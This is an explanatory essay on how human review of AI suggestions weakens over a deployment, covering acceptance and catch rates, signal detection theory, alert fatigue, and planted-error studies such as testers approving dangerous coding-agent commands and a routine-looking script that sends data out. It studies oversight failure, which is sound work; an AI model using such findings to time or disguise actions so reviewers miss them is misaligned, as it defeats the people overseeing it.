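# Measuring how human review of AI suggestions weakens over a deployment's lifetime

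## What human review is meant to do and how it can weaken

In human review of AI suggestions, a person checks a system's proposal to take an action, or its objection to one, before it takes effect, and can reject or change it. Hospitals, software companies and social media platforms rely on this kind of review, mostly because their AI systems are accurate enough to be useful but still make enough mistakes to need checking.

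Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output and to disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. But a person can have all these powers and never use them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, therefore counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves decisions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also treats a decision as in effect automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, similarly consider oversight effective when it reliably reduces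 the risks of using the system.

An organisation can keep the powers, the names and the timestamps in place for years while the improvement dwindles to nothing.

### A developer, a doctor and a moderator

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes code and runs commands on a developer's machine. Under manual review, it asks the developer for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are able to object.

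A doctor orders codeine for a patient whose record lists an allergy to morphine. The ordering software halts the order and shows an alert, which the doctor either accepts or overrides with a reason picked from a list. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 such alerts at one Alabama hospital in 2023, of which prescribers overrode 98.9%. The alerts come from matching rules in a drug database, not a learned model, so they are not AI in the current sense. But the doctor is in much the same position as someone reviewing AI suggestions, and hospitals have logged such alerts for far longer than anyone has logged the work of AI agents.

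Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post contains, say, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human team. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer judges a queue of posts one by one and can make the final decision. The technology learns from those decisions, so a moderator who approves a wrong flag may teach the model to repeat the mistake.

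Ordinary logs provide two measures of what reviewers do. The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions shown that the reviewer accepts or approves. The override rate is the share of a system's warnings or recommendations that the reviewer sets aside. Two other measures are needed to tell whether the reviewer chose well, which acceptance and override rates do not measure. The catch rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer stops, and the false objection rate is the share of good suggestions that the reviewer rejects. A wrong suggestion that passes review and takes effect is an escaped error.

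Review is nominal when people still record it but the reviewer accepts wrong suggestions as often as good ones. A reviewer who approves everything fits this definition, with a catch rate and a false objection rate of zero. So does a reviewer who flips a coin, even though that person's log would show many rejections.

### Rising acceptance, rising overrides

The easiest way for a developer to respond to a prompt is to approve it. If the developer stops reading, approvals go up and errors get past review. A moderator reviewing posts that a model has flagged is in the same position when confirming the flag takes the least effort.

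Inattention has the opposite effect on the doctor's acceptance rate. The alert warns against an order the doctor has already decided on, and the easy response is to carry on with it. A doctor who stops reading alerts therefore overrides more of them. The harm comes from false objections, in which the doctor dismisses a justified warning and the patient gets the drug. An observer used to watching for rising acceptance in coding tools would misread this hospital badly, because its falling acceptance rate would look like doctors thinking more independently.

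In both settings the reviewer has stopped telling good suggestions from bad, and only the direction of the drift differs.

The Alabama figures look like such a drift. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest, and one would expect a much lower rate for the life-threatening ones if prescribers were weighing each alert. But the alerts themselves were poor. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug recorded as the allergen, and in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could perhaps safely suppress more than half of the alerts, but they acknowledge that prescribers may also be overriding out of habit. Override rates alone are just as hard to interpret in the wider literature. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly,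 Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Expert raters judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

Warning systems also complicate review because they are silent most of the time. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, a person's response to a warning, from reliance. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines reliance as the tendency to take the absence of an alarm as a true sign that nothing is wrong. A doctor might dismiss nearly every alert and still skip checking the allergy list whenever the software shows no alert. An override rate does not measure those skipped checks.

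### Sessions, months and years

"Review weakens over time" can mean at least three different things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

The shortest timescale on which review can weaken is a single session. In Anthropic's experiment, each of 1,053 paid testers was shown one planted error (a known wrong suggestion inserted to test whether the reviewer stops it), which was a clearly dangerous command. About 17% of testers who saw it early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the experiment compares different people at different points in a session and does not show whether a night's sleep restores the higher rate.

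Review can also weaken over months as a reviewer gains experience. The natural measure of that experience is exposure, the number of AI suggestions the reviewer has already handled. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed ten or more pull requests from AI coding agents over seven months. (A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, normally reviewed before it is merged.) The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the late half. The remaining reviews were not all rejections, since a reviewer can also leave comments without a verdict. When the researchers modelled exposure and calendar date together, exposure accounted for the trend and the date added little. This is some evidence that individual reviewers changed with experience, rather than that something affected all of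 them at the same time.

The longest timescale is the years over which an organisation uses a system. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, examined 342,338 alerts at two large Boston hospitals from 2004 to 2013 and found that the override rate rose to 89.7% in the final year. For drug-allergy alerts generally, the systematic review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a rise from 83.3% to 87.6% over the same decade at two academic centres. An institution's override rate can climb without any individual doctor becoming less careful, because over ten years doctors come and go, and a hospital may change its alert rules and the allergy lists behind them.

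A change on one time scale can also look like a change on another. Suppose a team's reviewers catch 17% of dangerous commands while fresh and 5% once they are deep into a session, and that these rates never change. In January, 20% of prompts arrive deep in a session; by June, longer agent runs have raised that to 60%. The team's average catch rate falls from 14.6% to 9.8%. Someone who saw a steady decline on a monthly chart might rotate the reviewers, when shorter sessions would have fixed the problem. Staff turnover can instead hide a real decline. Even if every reviewer becomes less careful with experience, the organisation's average can stay flat because newcomers keep replacing veterans.

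In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in New York and found that the likelihood of accepting a given reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit. This compares clinicians with heavier and lighter loads of reminders. When the researchers tracked monthly acceptance of six newly launched reminders from the launch date, they found no decline, though a sample of six reminders and 46 clinicians is small and could have missed a modest one. People use "alert fatigue" for both lower acceptance under heavier loads and declining acceptance over time, but it matters to keep the two apart because this study found only the first.

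### What an acceptance rate can hide

Suppose a study does get the time scale right and finds that acceptance has risen. The arithmetic of acceptance limits what anyone can conclude from this. Let *e* be the share of suggestions that are wrong, *g* the chance that the reviewer accepts a good one, and *b* the chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong one. The false objection rate is then 1 − *g* and the catch rate is 1 − *b*. Adding up the good suggestions accepted and the wrong suggestions accepted gives

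$$\text{acceptance rate} = (1-e)\,g + e\,b.$$

Suppose a fifth of the suggestions in a new deployment are wrong (*e* = 0.20), and the reviewer accepts 90% of the good ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 suggestions, the reviewer accepts 72 of the 80 good ones and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. The acceptance rate is 80%, with 8 escaped errors.

A year later, the reviewer accepts 88% of the AI's suggestions. This could be because the AI improved and only 4% of its suggestions are now wrong, while the reviewer behaves exactly as before. It could also be because the AI is unchanged and the reviewer now accepts 80% of the wrong suggestions.

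| | *e* | *g* | *b* | Acceptance rate | Escaped errors per 100 suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 80% | 8 |
| The AI improves | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 88% | 1.6 |
| The reviewer slackens | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 88% | 16 |

The log shows the same acceptance rate in both histories, but ten times as many errors get past review in one as in the other. The acceptance rate alone therefore cannot show whether the AI has improved or the reviewer has become less careful.

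Rearranging the formula shows why. The acceptance rate equals *g* − *e*(*g* − *b*), where *g* − *b*, the quantity of interest, is the gap between the reviewer's acceptance rates for good and wrong suggestions. With *g* fixed, one can calculate only the product of that gap and the error share from the log. The product falls from 0.10 to 0.02 in both histories, in one because errors became rare and in the other because the gap narrowed.

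As the AI gets better, the acceptance rate becomes less sensitive to what the reviewer does. With *e* at 0.04, a reviewer who slackens from *b* = 0.40 to *b* = 0.80 raises acceptance only from 88% to 89.6%, which would be hard to distinguish from noise on most dashboards, but the number of escaped errors doubles. *b* can also rise without any slackening if the errors that a better AI still makes are harder to spot.

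This is the main difficulty with the pull request study. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code over time, and that rising approval would be rational if the agents improved. They lean towards habituation, a weakening response to something met repeatedly, because the reviewers' comments also became sparser. The formula does not include those comments, and the approval rate could not have provided this evidence.

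A reviewer can also become more lenient without losing any ability to tell good suggestions from bad. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, separates these two changes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who receive AI advice. Discrimination, written *d′*, is *z*(*g*) − *z*(*b*), where *z* converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Response bias, the general inclination to accept or reject, is a separate number. In the worked example, the reviewer's *d′* falls from about 1.5 to about 0.4. A reviewer who kept the original *d′* but became more inclined to accept would also reach 88% acceptance, by accepting about 96% of the good suggestions and 57% of the wrong ones, with about 11 escaped errors per 100 suggestions. The remedy in this third history is different, because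 the reviewer can still recognise errors and needs only a stricter threshold.

A low acceptance rate doesn't show that review is working either. Berger and colleagues studied cases where a person's first judgement conflicted with the AI's advice, across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. People accepted the advice 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. They would look vigilant in an acceptance log because they rejected most of the advice, but their *d′*, calculated from those two averages, is roughly 0.4, about the same as that of the slackened reviewer in the example. This weak discrimination is more worrying than the low acceptance, which may not carry over to the workplace because many reviewers there never commit to an answer before seeing the advice, as these people did.

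The formula also applies to warnings if a justified warning counts as a good suggestion and a false alarm as a wrong one. The override rate is then 1 minus the acceptance rate. Suppose 90% of a system's alerts are false alarms, and a careful doctor heeds 80% of the justified alerts and 1% of the false ones. That doctor overrides 91% of all alerts, which would worry an auditor who saw only the override rate.

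Extreme acceptance rates do, however, limit how much the review can be achieving. Prescribers in the Alabama hospital accepted about 1.1% of the alerts. If even one alert in twenty justified changing the order, they heeded at most about a fifth of the justified ones. Developers who refuse 3% of permission prompts cannot be stopping more than 3 bad commands for every 100 prompts, however carefully they read. A more precise estimate requires data that the acceptance log does not contain, either an independent estimate of *e* from a later audit of the suggestions or a direct measurement of *b* from planted errors.

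## Why reviewers might check less over time, and what each explanation predicts

Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied people who watch for rare problems and have proposed several reasons why they miss more of them over time. The watcher may tire, trust the equipment too much, stop expecting problems, grow used to the warnings, face too many of them or lose the skill to recognise a fault. A reviewer may also reasonably decide that checking is no longer worth the time. An organisation needs to know which explanation applies to its own reviewers, because a rest break would help a tired reviewer but not one who has lost the skill.

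Timing helps separate the explanations, since tiredness sets in within minutes while skills fade over months or years. It also helps to know whether the reviewer has stopped noticing errors, has become reluctant to object, or has stopped checking.

### Noticing less, objecting less or not looking

In signal detection theory, each suggestion gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong suggestions look more suspicious on average, but impressions vary, so the impressions of good and wrong suggestions form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer objects to anything that looks more suspicious than some cut-off. Because the curves overlap, no cut-off stops every wrong suggestion without also stopping some good ones.

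Discrimination, *d′*, also called sensitivity, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, *c*, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the reviewer's cut-off. At *c* = 0 the reviewer leans neither way, and a positive *c* means a reluctance to object. Both come from the catch rate and the false objection rate:

$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false objection rate})$$

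$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(\text{catch rate}) + z(\text{false objection rate})\big]$$

Here *z* is again a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide.

In this example, a reviewer at first catches 60% of wrong suggestions and objects to 10% of good ones. Since *z*(60%) is 0.253 and *z*(10%) is −1.282, *d′* is 1.53 and *c* is 0.51. Some months later, the catch rate has halved to 30%. The table shows three ways this could have happened, assuming that 5% of the AI's suggestions are wrong throughout.

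| | Catch rate | False objection rate | *d′* | *c* | Acceptance rate | Share of objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 87.5% | 24% |
| Later, reluctant to object | 30% | 2.5% | 1.44 | 1.24 | 96.1% | 39% |
| Later, notices less | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 89.0% | 14% |
| Later, skips half the suggestions | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 | 93.8% | 24% |

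Escaped errors rise from 2 to 3.5 per 100 suggestions in all three cases. The acceptance rate jumps when the reviewer becomes reluctant and hardly moves when the reviewer notices less, so a dashboard that tracks acceptance would miss the loss of sensitivity almost completely. The share of objections that turn out to be justified separates the cases better. It rises with reluctance, because the reviewer now objects only to the most blatant errors. It falls when the reviewer notices less, and it stays put when the reviewer skips suggestions at random and checks the rest as before. (It also falls when the AI improves, so anyone using it needs some idea of the error rate.)

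The value of *c* can change even when the reviewer is as willing to object as before. In the "notices less" row, *c* rises from 0.51 to 0.90 although the reviewer objects to good suggestions exactly as often. The cut-off stays in the same place relative to the good suggestions, but the wrong suggestions now look more like good ones, which shifts the midpoint from which *c* is measured. Skipping also changes both numbers, even though the reviewer is just as perceptive and willing to object when they do look at a suggestion.

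A falling catch rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make the same criticism of laboratory research on sustained attention, where the usual tasks often produce too few false alarms to calculate sensitivity and threshold reliably. The same problem arises with reviewers who almost never object.

### Long watches

In 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). Mackworth simulated the job with a clock test, in which people watched a pointer move in small steps and reported the occasional double step. National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly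 over the rest of a two-hour session. In later studies of this decline, called the vigilance decrement, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that researchers began applying signal detection theory to the decrement in the early 1960s. In many experiments, watchers remained just as able to detect a signal but became more reluctant to report one, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. National Academies Press links real losses of sensitivity to very demanding tasks, in which signals are hard to tell from the background, events come fast, or the watcher has to hold information in memory.

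For reviewers, this explanation predicts that the catch rate falls within each session and recovers after a rest. Mackworth found that breaks and shorter watches helped. If sessions stay the same length, the monthly average should stay level. People also detect fewer signals when the non-signal events between them come faster, even when the proportion of signals is the same. If a coding agent doubled its prompts per hour, a developer could therefore miss more dangerous commands even if the agent proposed them no more often.

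It is less clear how far this applies to complicated material. When observers had to monitor three displays at once, the decrement appeared from the first signal. But in other experiments, with 6 to 36 sources to watch, performance hardly declined over several hours, although observers missed many signals throughout. Reviewing permission prompts or posts in a moderation queue is reasonably close to watching Mackworth's clock. A pull request stays on the screen until someone deals with it and takes some thought to understand, so the clock test is a weak guide to how reviewers will handle it.

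### Trusting a steady system

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss automation failures. Forty people used a computer flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while watching for system malfunctions that an automated routine failed to detect. The share of malfunctions the routine detected either stayed constant, at a low or high level, or alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants noticed far fewer of the routine's failures when that share was constant.

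When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently under both kinds of automation. This suggests that complacency arises mostly because busy people shift their attention away from whatever seems to work without them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) also gives attention the central role. It reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

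A developer who approves an agent's commands while writing something else is much like the participants with three tasks. A moderator whose whole job is the queue is closer to the participants who only monitored, so complacency may be a poor explanation for that moderator's mistakes. If complacency is the cause, the log should show catch rates falling after a long uneventful period, mainly among people with other work to do, and recovering for a while after the AI fails visibly. Two hours in a simulator cannot show whether complacency keeps building over months.

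*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, adds that reviewers who read a machine's output first tend to adopt its assumptions, and that their independence declines with exposure. If so, a reviewer would come to miss the AI's own errors more often than errors from other sources. Ghanem proposes measuring the ratio of the two miss rates, which would be 1 for a reviewer whose blind spots are unrelated to the AI's. An organisation that tested its reviewers only with errors written by people could then overestimate how well they catch the AI's errors. The idea is plausible, but the paper contains no new experiment. The closest study it cites compared people with and without an AI assistant, and did not follow anyone as their exposure grew.

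### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

A better AI makes fewer errors, and people are worse at finding things that appear rarely. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in a 2005 visual search task. Observers missed 7% of targets when a target was present in half of the trials and 30% when one was present in 1% of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

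*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made observers much more reluctant to report a target, shifting their threshold by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift is probably smaller, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme results and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

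The effect also occurs in ordinary clinical work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammography cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine screening than in the later session. They may also have concentrated harder in a session set up for research, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

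How often reviewers catch a target seems to depend on how rare that kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who corrects an AI's clumsy phrasing every day could still be poor at catching a security flaw that the AI introduces once in a thousand suggestions.

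This prediction may depend on whether reviewers get feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shift was larger when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right. In one of two experiments in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), 106 people received such feedback and missed more targets when targets became rarer. Another 98 people did the same task without feedback. Rarity had no reliable effect on their misses, but they raised more false alarms. Cox suggests that people without feedback suspect they are missing targets and start to count more things as targets.

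Many reviewers of AI suggestions rarely find out whether a particular approval was right, so they are more like the people who got no feedback. As their AI improved, they might start objecting to more good suggestions, and their acceptance rate could even drop. But Cox's "rare" targets appeared in 20% of trials, far more often than errors from a good AI, and Evans and colleagues found more misses in a clinic where radiologists do not get an answer after each case. Rising misses still seem more likely, but the laboratory figures probably exaggerate the increase.

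If reviewers object less because errors are rare, their threshold for objecting should change with the AI's error rate. As errors become rarer, catches and false objections should both fall, and the remaining objections should be better than the error rate alone would suggest. National Academies Press describes several vigilance experiments in which people who had trained with frequent signals did better later, even once signals became rare. This suggests that reviewers who started when the AI was poor may catch more than colleagues who joined after it improved. Habituation predicts the reverse, because the longest-serving reviewers have had the most exposure.

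### Too familiar or too many

Ancker and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms of alert fatigue. One is habituation, which they call desensitisation. The other is overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or mental capacity to sort for relevance.

If reviewers habituate, their response should weaken as exposure accumulates, even if the daily volume never changes, and recover when the organisation withdraws an old alert or changes its appearance. Overload depends on the current volume, so a reviewer who checks 200 suggestions a day poorly should improve within days if the number drops to 50, regardless of how many they have already seen. The primary care records that Ancker and colleagues analysed fit overload better. Acceptance was lower among clinicians who received more reminders per visit or more repeated ones, and it did not decline over time for newly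 launched reminders. However, acceptance was unrelated to how many patients a clinician saw, so a busy schedule alone does not seem to cause the problem. As evidence for habituation, Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study of alerts that asked clinicians to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

A decline like that could mean that clinicians had got used to the alerts, had learned which ones were useless, or had already approached most of the suitable patients. To tell habituation from learning, researchers would have to look at the justified alerts separately. Doctors who have got used to the pop-up will neglect justified and unjustified alerts alike, while those who have learned which alerts are usually false will ignore those and still act on the others.

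Habituation mostly looks like skipping, since a reviewer who dismisses a familiar box without reading it has not judged its content. Overloaded reviewers may skip too, but they can also read everything too quickly to take it in, which lowers sensitivity.

### Forgetting how to do the work

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where operators who used to control a process by hand now watched a computer do it. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault, because people recall most easily what they use often and acquire this kind of knowledge only by applying it and seeing the results. An experienced operator who spends years monitoring may therefore become an inexperienced one. When the operator has to step in, something has probably gone wrong, and the job demands more skill than usual.

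Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A software team could have the same problem if its senior developers learned to program before coding agents existed and its newest members mostly approve what agents write. The team's average catch rate would then fall as the senior developers left, even if no individual got worse. If habituation were the cause, turnover should raise the average, because newcomers have had less exposure to AI suggestions.

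Skill loss reduces sensitivity over months or years. Subtle errors should get through first, since recognising them takes the most knowledge. Rest and smaller queues should make little difference. The reviewer should also perform worse when working without the AI, which none of the other explanations predicts.

Bainbridge argues from industrial experience and earlier studies, and did not measure how quickly reviewers lose their skill, but the paper's practical observations still hold. One traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them fill in a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A compulsory comment box on an approval form has the same weakness.

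### When checking less makes sense

All of these explanations treat less checking as a failure. But checking takes time, and as an AI improves, each check prevents less harm. If *e* is again the share of suggestions that are wrong, checking pays only while

$$e \times \text{catch rate} \times \text{cost of an error} > \text{cost of checking}.$$

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches 60% of errors, and an escaped error takes 100 minutes to repair. Checking then saves time overall only if *e* exceeds 2 / (0.6 × 100), or about 3.3%. When 10% of suggestions are wrong, a 2-minute check saves an average of 6 minutes of repair. When 2% are wrong, it saves only 1.2 minutes, so the reviewer would do better to skip it. False objections raise this threshold. If the reviewer also rejects 10% of good suggestions and each of those rejections wastes 5 minutes, the threshold becomes about 4.1%.

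A reviewer who stops checking at an error rate of 2% makes the right decision on these numbers, even though the review becomes nominal. Checking 100 suggestions would take 280 minutes, with 200 for review and 80 for repairs, while checking none of them would take 200 minutes, all for repairs. The problem is that the organisation may still be relying on the review as a safeguard.

The calculation depends on estimates that an individual reviewer can easily get wrong. One is the time needed to fix an error, which may vary enormously. If an error takes 10,000 minutes to fix, about a month of one person's work, the same check is worth doing whenever more than one suggestion in 3,000 is wrong. Reviewers who judge by the everyday errors they remember will stop checking far too early if a few errors take that long to fix.

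Some of the repair work may also fall on other people. If the reviewer spends only 10 of the 100 minutes of repair, and colleagues or customers spend the rest, the reviewer's own break-even point is 33%, ten times the correct one. A reviewer who is accountable only for the length of the queue has even less reason to check.

Reviewers also see only the errors they catch. In the example, checking is worthwhile if 5% of suggestions are wrong. But a reviewer who catches 60% of errors finds them in only 3% of suggestions, concludes that the AI's error rate is below the break-even point, and stops checking. The reviewer then finds no errors, and unless they later learn about the ones they missed, nothing will prompt them to start checking again if the AI gets worse or moves on to harder tasks.

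Sensible decisions to check less and psychological decline can also reinforce each other. If tiredness or lost skill cuts the catch rate from 60% to 30%, the break-even error rate doubles to 6.7%, so a reviewer who has become worse at checking has more reason to skip it.

Reviewers who save effort sensibly should still check where errors are likely or serious, and should check more when either the likelihood or the seriousness increases. Claude Code's users may be doing this, since they reject plans far more often than permission prompts, although the plans may simply be worse. Reviewers who are saving effort also spend less time on each suggestion, whereas those who have lost skill may take as long as before and still miss the error.

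Several of these explanations can apply to the same reviewer. In Anthropic's planted-command experiment, the drop in the blocking rate later in a session fits tiredness, complacency and habituation equally well, but it happened much too quickly to be skill loss. The rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues found over seven months was too slow to be a vigilance decrement, unless the reviewers' sessions were also getting longer.

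| Explanation | Time course | Main change in the reviewer | Pattern to look for in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Minutes; recovers with rest | Reluctant to object; notices less if the task is demanding | Fewer catches late in a session, with a level monthly average |
| Complacency | About 20 minutes in the laboratory; unknown over months | Looks less often | Fewer catches after a steady run, mainly among people with other work; recovery after a visible failure |
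| Rare errors | Follows the AI's error rate | Reluctant to object | Catches and false objections fall together; without feedback, false objections may rise instead |
| Habituation | Builds with exposure | Stops reading | Weaker response at constant volume, to justified and unjustified alerts alike; recovery when the format changes |
| Overload | Follows the current volume | Notices less or skips | Fewer catches on days with many suggestions; quick recovery when volume drops |
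| Loss of skill | Months to years | Notices less | Subtle errors escape first; worse work without the AI |
| Sensible economising | Follows error rates and costs | Chooses to skip | Less time on low-risk suggestions; checking continues on risky ones and returns when errors do |

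## Experiments that plant wrong suggestions

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Because the experimenter knows which suggestions are wrong, they won't mistake an improving AI for a reviewer who is becoming less careful.

It is hard to decide how many errors to plant. Planting many per person lets an experimenter track each reviewer's catch rate over time, but people catch errors more easily when errors are common. Planting one per person keeps errors rare and surprising, but shows only whether that person caught it. To find a trend, the experimenter must then compare people who were given the error early with others who were given it late.

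### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic planted one error per person in its August 2026 study of permission prompts in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

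Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated checker, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The checker's block rate did not change with session length, while the testers' fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

For an organisation that relies on these prompts, the low initial block rate is a bigger problem than the later decline. If all testers had blocked the dangerous command at the early rate of 17%, about 874 would still have approved it, compared with the 910 who did. Even a developer who was always past the fiftieth prompt would approve 95 of every 100 dangerous commands, compared with 83 at the early rate.

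The drop from 17% to 5% is unlikely to be chance. Anthropic does not report how many testers saw the command late, but even if only 100 did, the margin of error around 5% would run from about 2% to 11%, well below 17%.

A more serious worry is that the late group differed from the early group. Testers who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random. Suppose half the testers are careful and always block 30% of dangerous commands, and the other half are hasty and block 4%. Early in a session, the average is 17%. If careful testers make up only 4% of those who get past 50 prompts, the late average is 5%, although nobody's behaviour has changed. In this example, almost all the careful testers would have to stop before then, so this change in who remains probably explains only part of the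 drop.

Two other sources are further evidence that the decline may be real. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a 2026 browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The game's developer grouped the plays by how many commands the player completed, which removes much of the sorting problem. In every group, players missed fewer threats after the first couple of commands, then more towards the end. But time was running out by then, so they may just have been rushing.

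*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), an older laboratory experiment, also used one failure per person. In half-hour sessions, more people noticed a failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. This is better evidence of a decline than the coding study, because fixed-length sessions keep fast and slow workers from ending up in different groups. However, people whose only task was a complex monitoring job did equally well in both periods, which fits the efficient monitoring that Parasuraman and colleagues found when people had nothing else to do.

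The direction of the change is more likely to hold elsewhere than the 13.6% figure. Players of the browser game missed only a third of threats overall, and 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. But the game warned them about threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. This fits the laboratory finding that people catch more when targets are common. The players were also quick to object, and 45% of the time they blocked a harmless command that clears old build files. Only about a fifth of them caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

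How often reviewers catch an error also depends on its type. The command that players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. It looks routine, but it runs a script stored in the project, and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The script's text appeared in the agent's history just above the prompt. Anthropic planted only clearly dangerous commands, so its testers might have done worse with a threat like this.

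Developers at work may be more careful than Anthropic's testers, who had no systems of their own to protect. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people try harder. It is also unclear how much they resembled Claude Code's users. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but paid developers in the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison describes on his blog.

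The comparison with the automated checker needs more caution, because Anthropic sells the product that contains it and published the results to explain why it was making the checker the default. The comparison also doesn't count safe commands that were wrongly blocked, so a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands its checker or its testers blocked in the study.

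Still, the results help show how well people work as a backstop. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed (about 5%) and 137 of the 937 that it caught (about 15%), so the commands that got past the checker seem to have been harder for people as well. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### Radiologists and a system that had earned their trust

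In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to each rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

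| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. Its members had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA, the journal's publisher. All the readings came with a suggestion, so the study does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 images unaided. Some of those images may have been harder to rate.

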